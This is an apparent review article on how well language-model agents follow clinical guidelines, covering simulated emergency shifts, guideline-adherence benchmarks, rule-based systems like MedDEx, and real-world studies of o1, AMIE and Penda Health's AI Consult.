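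| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with clinical tools and a manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Before Yuan and colleagues added Asclepius, the best agent usually diagnosed the patient correctly but often gave the necessary treatment late or not at all. A test of diagnosis alone would have made it seem ready for clinical use.

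Yuan and colleagues traced the gap to three problems. As the shift went on, the agent followed its written instructions less closely. It often ordered only part of the recommended treatment or substituted a familiar drug for the one in the guideline, and sometimes ordered no specific treatment. When the queue grew, it attended to recent and easy cases while the sickest patients waited.

Asclepius is a set of additions to Claude Code, which here ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a shift, the main agent can consult a library of drug regimens and doses. Three helper agents handle recurring decisions: one picks the next patient, one settles the diagnosis, and one looks for missing treatment. Between shifts, a separate agent reads the records of what went wrong and rewrites the manual, but it may change the manual only if the same failure affected at least three patients.

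Over all ten batches of patients, Asclepius raised the score for critical actions by 25% and the score for timeliness by 13%. Six batches had supplied the records used to rewrite the manual, so the other four are a fairer test. On the 48 patients in those four, the score for critical actions rose by 22%. Timeliness also improved, but the gain could be due to chance. Scores from four other AI graders, from three companies, showed the same overall pattern. No single addition fixed all three habits, and the largest improvement came from using the additions together.

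Differences between the tasks probably explain the apparent contradiction with the AMIE result, which arises because Claude Opus 4.6 is far stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash and still benefited from added components. A strong model can already interview one patient and write a sensible plan, so extra agents can improve little. Tracking 12 patients for hours while following the same rules takes attention and memory as much as medical knowledge. Dividing up the work helps with that, though a future model may manage alone.

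Even with the additions, Asclepius scored only 3.67 out of 5 for critical actions. Claude Opus 4.6 is now well behind the best models, so a current model might score higher. Yuan and colleagues compared agents only with one another, not with doctors, and an emergency doctor with 12 patients and too few beds would miss some critical actions too.

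## Whether having the guidelines makes a model follow them

GPT-4 in the Mount Sinai test and the agents in the simulated emergency shifts didn't fully follow the guidance available to them, while AMIE usually did. Separating four abilities helps show why a model fails to follow a recommendation: knowing what a guideline recommends, finding the guideline that applies, matching its conditions to the patient, and acting on the result.

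### A recommendation about pancreatic cancer

NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan, in case of pancreatic cancer, for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, turn this into a rule that a computer can run. In plain words, the rule is:

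consider an urgent CT if (age ≥ 60) and (weight loss) and (at least one of: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation, new-onset diabetes)

Suppose a 63-year-old man sees his doctor about back pain. His record shows that he weighed 82 kg last year and weighs 74 kg today, but nobody has written "weight loss". A model that can recite the cancer guideline's recommendation of an urgent scan for back pain with weight loss might still fail to follow it. If the model searches for advice on back pain, it may never retrieve the cancer guideline. If it does, it still has to recognise the weight loss from the two measurements, request the scan and mark it urgent.

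An exam question that listed the man's age, weight loss and back pain would test only whether the AI knows the recommendation. Because NICE uses the word "consider", a doctor or an AI that learns he has been dieting might reasonably wait.

### From knowing a guideline to using it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured how far knowledge of guidelines carries over to patients. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, has three levels:

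| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | A clear clinical question with only the facts needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A real patient's full laboratory report, with the clinical problem left unstated | 0.182 to 0.447 |

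A team of 14 clinicians broke the expected answers into 6,411 criteria. For each criterion involving a medical claim, they recorded the supporting passage from a guideline, consensus statement or textbook so that others can check the basis for a mark. A model's score is the share of available points it earns. A response containing a listed dangerous error, such as altering a laboratory value, gets zero for that item.

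Every model got at least 311 of the 319 knowledge questions right, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the drop in scores from the top row to the others. But only the knowledge questions came with answer options, so scores would have dropped somewhat even if the models had used guidelines perfectly.

The breakdown of the real-world scenarios is more informative. One of them is about the risk of liver scarring in a person with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate that risk from routine results with the FIB-4 index:

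FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes. With invented values of 60 years, AST 50, ALT 64 and platelets 150, the index is 3,000 / (150 × 8) = 2.5. That is well above 1.3, the usual threshold for a further test such as a scan of liver stiffness. A model that receives only the laboratory report has to realise that it can calculate the index, remember the threshold and recommend the next test. Zhao and colleagues scored such steps separately:

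| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | 0.770 |
| Calculate an index or score | 0.392 |
| Match the findings to evidence | 0.165 |
| Apply the evidence to the patient | 0.366 |
| Recommend what to do next | 0.160 |
| Avoid the listed dangerous errors | 0.955 |

The models usually noticed the abnormal results and rarely made a dangerous error. They lost most of their points by leaving things out, as in the NOHARM test.

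The fall from 0.770 to 0.165 overstates the problem. To earn points for matching, a response had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could use the right rule without citing it. Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which suggests that the models had found evidence they didn't cite. The low score for recommendations may have a similar cause, since a model asked only to interpret a report may not propose next steps. The low scores for calculating and applying are harder to explain this way. They suggest that models that know the guidelines almost perfectly earn less than two-fifths of the points for using them when they aren't told what the patient's problem is.

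OpenEvidence, which searches medical publications before it answers, scored 0.702 for applying evidence, nearly twice the average. This is consistent with retrieval helping models apply evidence as well as recall it, but Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website and didn't test the general-purpose models with retrieval.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked the responses. To check its marking, three senior physicians independently judged 1,296 criteria in 159 responses. The model agreed with their majority 94.5% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with one another. It agreed with them least on whether a response had applied the evidence properly, which was also where the physicians disagreed most among themselves. All 159 responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and nobody checked the marking of the standardised scenarios.

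Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.058 for each extra 1,000 characters. The test was entirely in Chinese, so a model that relied on an equivalent American guideline may have lost points. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether 0.447 is a poor score or a respectable one.

### With the whole guideline in front of the model

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEGA-CDP, a test that gives the model the full text of a guideline with each case, so that the model doesn't need to know the guideline already or find it. The guideline contains everything needed to settle the case.

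GPT-5.2 converted each of 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into a tree of yes-or-no questions about the patient, with a conclusion at the end of every branch. Each route through a tree is a pathway, and GPT-5.2 invented a patient to fit each of the 42,353 pathways. For the man with back pain, the pathway might be: aged 60 or over (yes), weight loss (yes), diarrhoea (no), back pain (yes), so consider an urgent CT. The test uses 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines.

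The model has to write out its steps as well as its conclusion. GPT-5.4 Mini then rates how well each of those steps matches each step of the reference pathway, and the ratings become match scores between 0 and 1. An algorithm called dynamic time warping lines up the two sequences as closely as possible without changing the order of either. If the best alignment contains *K* pairs of steps, then

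mismatch = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − match)

For example, the reference pathway might be age, weight loss, back pain, while the model goes straight from age to back pain. If those two steps match perfectly and the closest match to weight loss has a similarity score of 0.25, the mismatch is (0 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or 25%. When two people judged which of two pathways was closer to the reference, the measure matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as their choices matched each other.

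Chen and colleagues ran 16 models in two ways. In one, the model reads a summary of the case. In the other, it has to interview a simulated patient by asking one yes-or-no question at a time. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Mismatch, summary | Correct, summary | Mismatch, interview | Correct, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
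| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 26.7% |

Even with the guidelines, the best model reached the wrong conclusion for about a quarter of the patients. GPT-5.4 followed the pathways most closely but was right less often than Claude, perhaps because one mistake near the end can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every earlier step is correct. Versions of Qwen that reason at length before answering strayed further from the pathways than versions that don't.

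Models departed from the pathways by omitting steps, adding unnecessary ones, skipping ahead, or reversing the order. Some of these errors matter more than others. Whether a model checks the patient's weight or age first makes no difference, but the "wrong" order still increases its measured mismatch with the pathway. In other cases order matters a great deal, as when NICE advises doctors to offer a pancreatic CT before draining a blocked bile duct.

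I doubt that the scores measure only the models' failings, because Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, came within about two points of GPT-5.4 on conclusions from the summaries. A likely explanation is that the guidelines are ambiguous and GPT-5.2 resolved each ambiguity in one way, so a model that read the text differently would be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues found problems in fewer than 1% of the cases they sampled, but they were looking for contradictions between the tree, pathway and case, which wouldn't reveal a second reasonable reading of the guideline.

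The interview results should be read with even more caution. If a model asks about something the case doesn't mention, the simulated patient makes up a plausible answer. That answer can lead the model to a different branch of the guideline, which it may follow correctly and still reach a conclusion that counts as wrong. GPT-5.4 also failed to complete about a quarter of its interviews in the required format. Still, accuracy fell by about 40 points on average, which is too much for formatting failures alone to explain. Claude completed 99% of its interviews, and its accuracy still fell by 30 points.

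### Letting a program apply the rules

If models stray from a written procedure, one obvious remedy is to have a program control the steps. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Oniani, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned a covid guideline into a decision tree. A program put one question at a time to the model and followed the branch for its answer. On 39 invented patients, GPT-4's F-score, which penalises both missed and wrong answers, rose from 0.47 without the guideline to 1.00 with this method. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also guides a model through a guideline's conditions step by step.

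In *Evidence Is All You Need*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024) asked the model only to choose which of 224 topics in the American College of Radiology's guidance fitted the patient, and a program then looked up the recommended scan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was at least 40% higher when it chose a topic than when it named a scan itself. A wrong topic didn't always lead to the wrong scan, since blunt and penetrating injuries, for instance, call for the same X-rays.

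MedDEx (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*) applies the idea to whole treatment plans in three steps. First, a language model reads the record and fills in a form that permits only a fixed set of answers. A program then calculates anything that follows from those answers, such as the stage of a cancer, and works through the guideline's rules to select the part that applies. The same answers always lead to the same part. Finally, the model writes the plan using only that part of the guideline.

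For lung cancer that hasn't spread to distant organs, the program makes these checks in order:

1. If a surgeon has already removed the cancer, use the advice on treatment after surgery.
2. If the cancer has reached the most distant group of lymph nodes (N3), treat it as inoperable.
3. If it has reached nearer nodes in the centre of the chest (N2), or the tumour is large or invasive (T3 or T4), treat it as possibly operable.
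4. Otherwise, treat it as operable.

Surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour from one patient. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene that some drugs target. The model recorded these facts, the program calculated the stage as T1bN1M0, and the first check sent the case to treatment after surgery. The model then recommended osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's doctor had. A rival system missed the cancerous node. Another, MedAgents, did not determine whether it was treating the patient before or after surgery, and suggested chemotherapy or any drug in osimertinib's class.

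Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with systems that leave the decision to the model, several of which have it reason repeatedly or debate with copies of itself. All used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on MEGA-CDP:

| Method | Agreement with the correct conclusion | Model calls per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 83.2% | 1.0 | 49.7 |
| One prompt with retrieved guideline passages | 76.0% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
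| MedAgents (a panel of simulated specialists) | 77.2% | 20.5 | 211.1 |
| MDAgents (a panel only for complex cases) | 78.6% | 17.1 | 399.3 |
| MA-RAG (repeated rounds of retrieval) | 83.7% | 5.9 | 164.9 |
| DermAgent (a planner, an executor and a critic) | 72.7% | 2.9 | 307.6 |
| MedDEx | 96.3% | 2.3 | 15.0 |

The same model scored 60.9% in Chen and colleagues' own test, so the two scales aren't interchangeable. Within the table, though, most of the extra reasoning lowered scores. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test, MedDEx led by less than half a point, but it took about one second per case, compared with 152 for MedAgents.

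MedDEx had a large advantage on MEGA-CDP because Lu and colleagues compiled its rules from the benchmark's own trees, which also determine the right answers. All the methods had the same guideline knowledge, so the comparison is a fair test of which method best applies a given set of rules. But it doesn't show that anyone could extract such good rules from a guideline's text, which a hospital would need to do.

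The lung cancer results are better evidence because Lu and colleagues wrote those rules from published guidelines and compared the plans with those of the patients' own doctors. With another small model and English records, MedDEx scored 57.6 out of 100 for agreement with the doctors' plans, against 49.2 for MedAgents. It got the exact stage right for only 26.9% of patients, which is poor even though it is four times MedAgents' rate.

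The clearest evidence on whether a model follows a guideline it is given comes from a smaller experiment on the same patients. Lu and colleagues gave a model the correct stage and the other facts, and asked it to choose which of nine treatment situations applied. With only a list of the situations, it made the same choice as the patient's doctor 38.3% of the time. Adding the guideline's exact rules for choosing raised this to 59.5%, and telling the model to reason step by step didn't improve it further. A program that applied the same rules to the same facts matched the doctor 79.9% of the time. When told to reason step by step, the model picked the right broad group of situations as often as the program did, 94.2% of the time, so most of its errors were between situations in the same group.

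The program can make the wrong choice even with correct rules if the form it receives contains an error, such as a cancerous node the model missed. When Lu and colleagues replaced the form with a free-text summary and let the model estimate the stage, the program's choices matched the doctors' only 24.7% of the time, down from 67.0% with the full system.

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and may apply nine rules without help, just as newer models needed less of AMIE's machinery. Nobody has run MedDEx with one of them. Even if MedDEx lost its lead in accuracy, a hospital might still prefer it because staff can see exactly which fact led to which treatment.

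### Who writes the rules

Engineers have tried for decades to turn guidelines into computer programs, using languages such as Arden Syntax, PROforma and GLIF. The programs ran well enough, but experts had to code every recommendation by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes the same bottleneck with the current standard, Clinical Quality Language, because people still have to turn ambiguous prose into strict logic and standard medical codes.

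Supporters reply that language models can now do the coding. For MedDEx, two AI coding assistants drafted the rules. Lu and colleagues tested the rules and read through them, but no independent clinicians checked them. In a harder test of this approach, Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 convert NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer by listing the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and then the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text.

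The model rarely invented anything. It more often dropped a detail, such as the word "urgent", and it struggled with instructions about order, including the one about the bile duct. Some recommendations can't become rules about a patient, such as the one that every regional cancer network should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan. On average, the clinicians judged only 54.8% of the lung cancer translations completely correct. The translations are a useful first draft, but someone who knows lung cancer would have to check every line.

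Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patients. About 89% of the system's recommendations were right, but it missed nearly a quarter of those it should have made. The researchers attribute most of these errors to how the model read the patients' details, not to the rules. One recommendation accounts for seven of the 18 omissions. As is typical of coded systems, the same fault can affect many patients, but correcting it once may fix all of those errors.

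Missing information causes a subtler problem, because the type of logic Gupta and colleagues used treats anything absent from the record as false. If nobody has tested the 63-year-old for diabetes, the program treats him as not having it. MedDEx may have a similar weakness. Under the rules as Lu and colleagues list them, a patient with advanced lung cancer and no recorded mutation gets the advice for tumours without one, even if nobody has tested the tumour. A safer program would have a third answer, "unknown", and request the test before choosing a treatment. An agent that can order tests is well suited to this, but neither team has combined one with such a program.

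A hospital that uses coded rules also has to find and revise the affected ones whenever a guideline changes, whereas with retrieval it only has to replace the document. Updating the rules is easier if each one is linked to its source. Zhao and colleagues designed the links in Med Evidence Bench partly for this purpose, but they haven't yet tried them on a revised guideline. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a way to turn recommendations into decision trees and then into short computer programs, with the aim of building their logic into the model itself. That could remove the need for a separate program, but developers would presumably have to retrain the model after each important change.

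### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. To handle this, earlier coded systems relied on experts to label the purpose of each treatment and write policies for resolving conflicts. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) attributes these systems' failure to spread to this manual work.

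Xie and Du looked for conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors. They used a language model to translate the recommendations into logic, corrected its mistakes, and had a program compare the rules in pairs. The program found 2,442 pairs that conflict only in patients who meet both sets of conditions. For example, one rule recommends the drug for people with diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, and another forbids it for people whose blood pressure is low enough to cause symptoms. Xie and Du report that such pairs make up 90.6% of all conflicts, but their counts give about 94%.

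The 2,442 contradictions are less alarming than they look, because a program could probably resolve many of them by ranking safety warnings above recommendations. When a drug would help a patient's kidneys but the patient is fainting from low blood pressure, a doctor treats the warning as an exception to the recommendation, at least until the blood pressure recovers. Ranking warnings first wouldn't settle every case, since a warning may be mild and the benefit large.

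A model that reads both guidelines may not notice the clash. When Xie and Du showed GPT-5 pairs of rules, it detected only 18.6% of the conflicts, while their own system detected 89.8%. The test favoured their system because they built the test set from its output, after experts had corrected it. Before correction, about one in five of the rules their system translated was wrong, most often because it had lost its context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone.

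Another 37 pairs contradict each other. For patients on dialysis or with almost no kidney function, one rule is to continue the drug and another is to stop it. A program can detect this reliably, but it has no basis for choosing unless somebody has decided which guideline takes priority. Xie and Du leave resolving conflicts to future work. Until then, a system that finds such a pair should probably show both recommendations to a doctor, who can consider how recent the evidence is and ask what the patient wants.

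## Whether success in simulation carries over to real patients

Most of the agents described so far treated simulated patients, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Several groups have now tested language models in settings closer to real care. In some studies the model only read patients' records, while in others it interviewed patients or advised clinicians during a visit. A good result is stronger evidence for letting a model decide treatment if it comes from a study in which the model's output could affect patients' treatment.

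### Second opinions from emergency records

The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The journal Science published the work in April 2026.

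For that experiment they randomly chose 80 people whom the hospital had admitted to a general ward or intensive care over two weeks, and retrieved 79 of the records. They copied what each record contained at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission. From the same text, o1 and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians worked out the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, and graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

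| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published version covers 76 patients. epocrates gives its triage scores as 67.1% for o1 and between 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians.

The researchers didn't clean up the records first, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, therefore concludes in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that o1 "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". This partly answers the objection that models do well only on tidied-up histories.

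The experiment shows that o1 can interpret a real record, but clinicians had gathered all the information in it, so o1 didn't have to ask a question or choose a test. At triage, a nurse had already questioned the patient and written down a presumptive diagnosis. The later records included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, so o1 and the two physicians were partly reading other doctors' conclusions. That may be why o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage to three at admission.

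Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and that diagnosis is only part of this. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey makes a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He objects to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The hospital had also admitted every patient in the sample, so the experiment can't show whether o1 would recognise someone who could safely go home. Peter Brodeur told Fortune that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good.

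Results on the written cases were more mixed than the preprint's title suggests. On 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, an early version of the model, o1-preview, listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. It did far better than doctors on five management cases, but it wasn't significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, a comparison based on only 18 cases. On six other diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74% for physicians using their usual resources, but the gap could have been chance. The preprint nonetheless reports "superhuman performance in every experiment". The version published in Science dropped "superhuman" from the title. According to its discussion, as quoted by allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, existing benchmarks may overstate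 how well models handle messy clinical data.

### AMIE interviews patients in Boston

Google's AMIE had outscored physicians in consultations with patient actors, and it then interviewed real patients at a Boston hospital. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments there. Between April and November 2025, each had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history, then told the patient which diagnoses were possible. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

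The study left out many of the patients who might have been hardest for AMIE. Participants had to have a single complaint, already belong to the clinic, list English as their main language and own a computer, not just a phone. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant women because of the hospital's ethics rules, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on those. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period, but the participants were generally younger.

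A physician watched every chat live through a video call with screen sharing and could stop it if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat was upsetting the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat, although 100 closely watched conversations can't rule out uncommon harms. Supervisors interjected in three chats, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that an operation was still to come when the patient had already had it.

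The study appeared in The Lancet in October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six of the chats. Supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards and were told to correct any errors they had noticed. Patients therefore never had to rely on AMIE alone, and the study can't show what they would have done if they had.

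Two of the 100 patients didn't attend their appointments. For the other 98, three physicians reviewed the medical record eight weeks later and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 56% of patients, in its top three for 75% and somewhere in its list of up to seven for 90%. A doctor who can examine the patient can narrow down such a list, but an agent acting alone would have to choose which diagnosis to treat, and AMIE's first choice was wrong for 43 of the 98 patients.

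The 90% may also be slightly too high. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often the clinician's own conclusion from the visit. The clinician could have read AMIE's list beforehand. If AMIE listed a strained muscle and the clinician agreed, that counted as a success for AMIE even if both were wrong. AMIE tended to score higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the 52 may have had illnesses that were easier to diagnose.

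### Plans that nobody carried out

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans from the medical record. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, consider that gap unsurprising, because AMIE had no access to patients' medical records and couldn't examine them. The clinicians knew what was easy to arrange at their own clinic. They could also read AMIE's interview before making their plans, so the study compared AMIE alone with doctors who had some help from AMIE. With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference in safety isn't good evidence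 that the plans were equally safe.

Most importantly, neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's management plan, which the system stored for the researchers. Patients who asked could hear about possible next steps to discuss with their clinician, but nobody used the stored plan to order tests or prescribe drugs. The reviewers could therefore judge whether a plan looked safe, but not whether the patient could have afforded it, would have kept to it or would have got better.

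AMIE's interviews with patients probably affected care. Clinicians who read the transcript or summary and filled in a survey said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases and was helpful in 75%. When interviewed, they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. But the study had no comparison group of patients who didn't talk to AMIE, so it can't show whether the changes helped patients.

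### Advice on the clinician's screen in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model to advise clinicians while they can still act on the advice. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. As the clinician types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a green tick, a yellow warning that the clinician may open, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can dismiss a red alert and continue as planned. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

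Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the main part of the study, independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They found fewer errors in every category:

| Type of error | Reduction with the AI | Visits needed to prevent one error |
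|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These reductions are worthwhile, but the error rates were very high to begin with. The figures for treatment imply that the share of visits with an error fell from about 57% to 49%, so by the reviewers' standards, about half of the patients still had a treatment error when their clinician had the AI.

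The reviewers' standards also varied. Pairs of physicians scored 0.22 for agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians judged only the notes, and a tool that reminds clinicians to record missing details could improve the notes more than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

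The AI may have had less to improve because Penda already used an older, simpler program. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its software. Together with other efforts to improve care, the decision trees raised guideline adherence from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Korom and colleagues say this system did little for history-taking, diagnosis and the many conditions it didn't cover, where they hoped a language model would help.

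### A trial that followed the patients

A trial in Penda's clinics then tested whether fewer errors meant healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel decided which patients had treatment failure within 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre describes it as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

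Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups drew on clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. The plausible range for the adjusted estimate runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. A small benefit is therefore still plausible, but a large one is unlikely.

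In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the AI had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan in their notes. But the researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents a patient, which more than covered the four cents the model cost to run.

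Clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. In the 2025 study, Penda had the same problem and responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then dropped to 20%, compared with 40% without the tool. The randomised trial added no such incentives, so it may understate what the AI could do if clinicians used its advice more, but it is a fair test of what happens when a clinic introduces the tool without them.

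Several other things could have hidden a benefit. The trial started four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Most patients had illnesses that get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so even an excellent tool could have prevented few failures. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

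The trial could also have missed some benefits. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri says she listened to an infant's heart because of AI Consult. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she had, and the baby had seemed well for the next 14 days, the trial might have counted the missed diagnosis as a success. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that two weeks is too short to judge some of the most valuable advice.

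### What real patients change

Simulated patients usually have the problem described in the scenario. In the Boston study, two patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. One patient's concern was related to pregnancy and the other's to mental health, both of which the study excluded, and the mismatch emerged only during the chat with AMIE. An agent that began by looking up a guideline for the recorded complaint would have started with the wrong guideline.

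Information is also harder to get in a real clinic. In a simulated hospital, an agent that asks for a blood pressure receives one if it is on file. AI Consult can only work with what a busy clinician has typed, and sometimes nobody has measured the blood pressure. Penda made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but it had to be more lenient about gaps in the history because its clinicians couldn't have recorded every detail that might reasonably have been useful. Requiring a complete history would probably have improved the model's advice but led clinicians to stop reading it.

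A sensible recommendation may be useless in a clinic that can't carry it out. Penda, for example, had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests its clinics couldn't do. AMIE's less practical plans in Boston suggest that this is a problem in rich countries too.

Advice also has to arrive at the right moment, but bad timing in a clinic wouldn't lower a model's score in a simulation. Penda first considered running the model when a patient left the consulting room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Some clinicians wrote up their notes only after the patient had collected the medicine, so even a correct warning came too late. In Boston, clinicians said in 27% of their surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material before the visit.

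The patient also has to get the treatment. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians across both groups newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 adults, but only 59 (21%) started treatment. Some of the others may have been waiting for a second reading, which is often good practice. The diabetes figures are harder to explain this way. Clinicians classified 3,025 people as at risk of type 2 diabetes but tested only 166 (about 5%), and having the AI made no clear difference to how often they tested.

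### No trial of the whole sequence

No published trial appears to have let a language model question real patients, choose their tests, diagnose them and treat them without a clinician making the decisions. The closest were the insulin trial, which covered only dosing, and the Cedars-Sinai study, where physicians still saw every patient.

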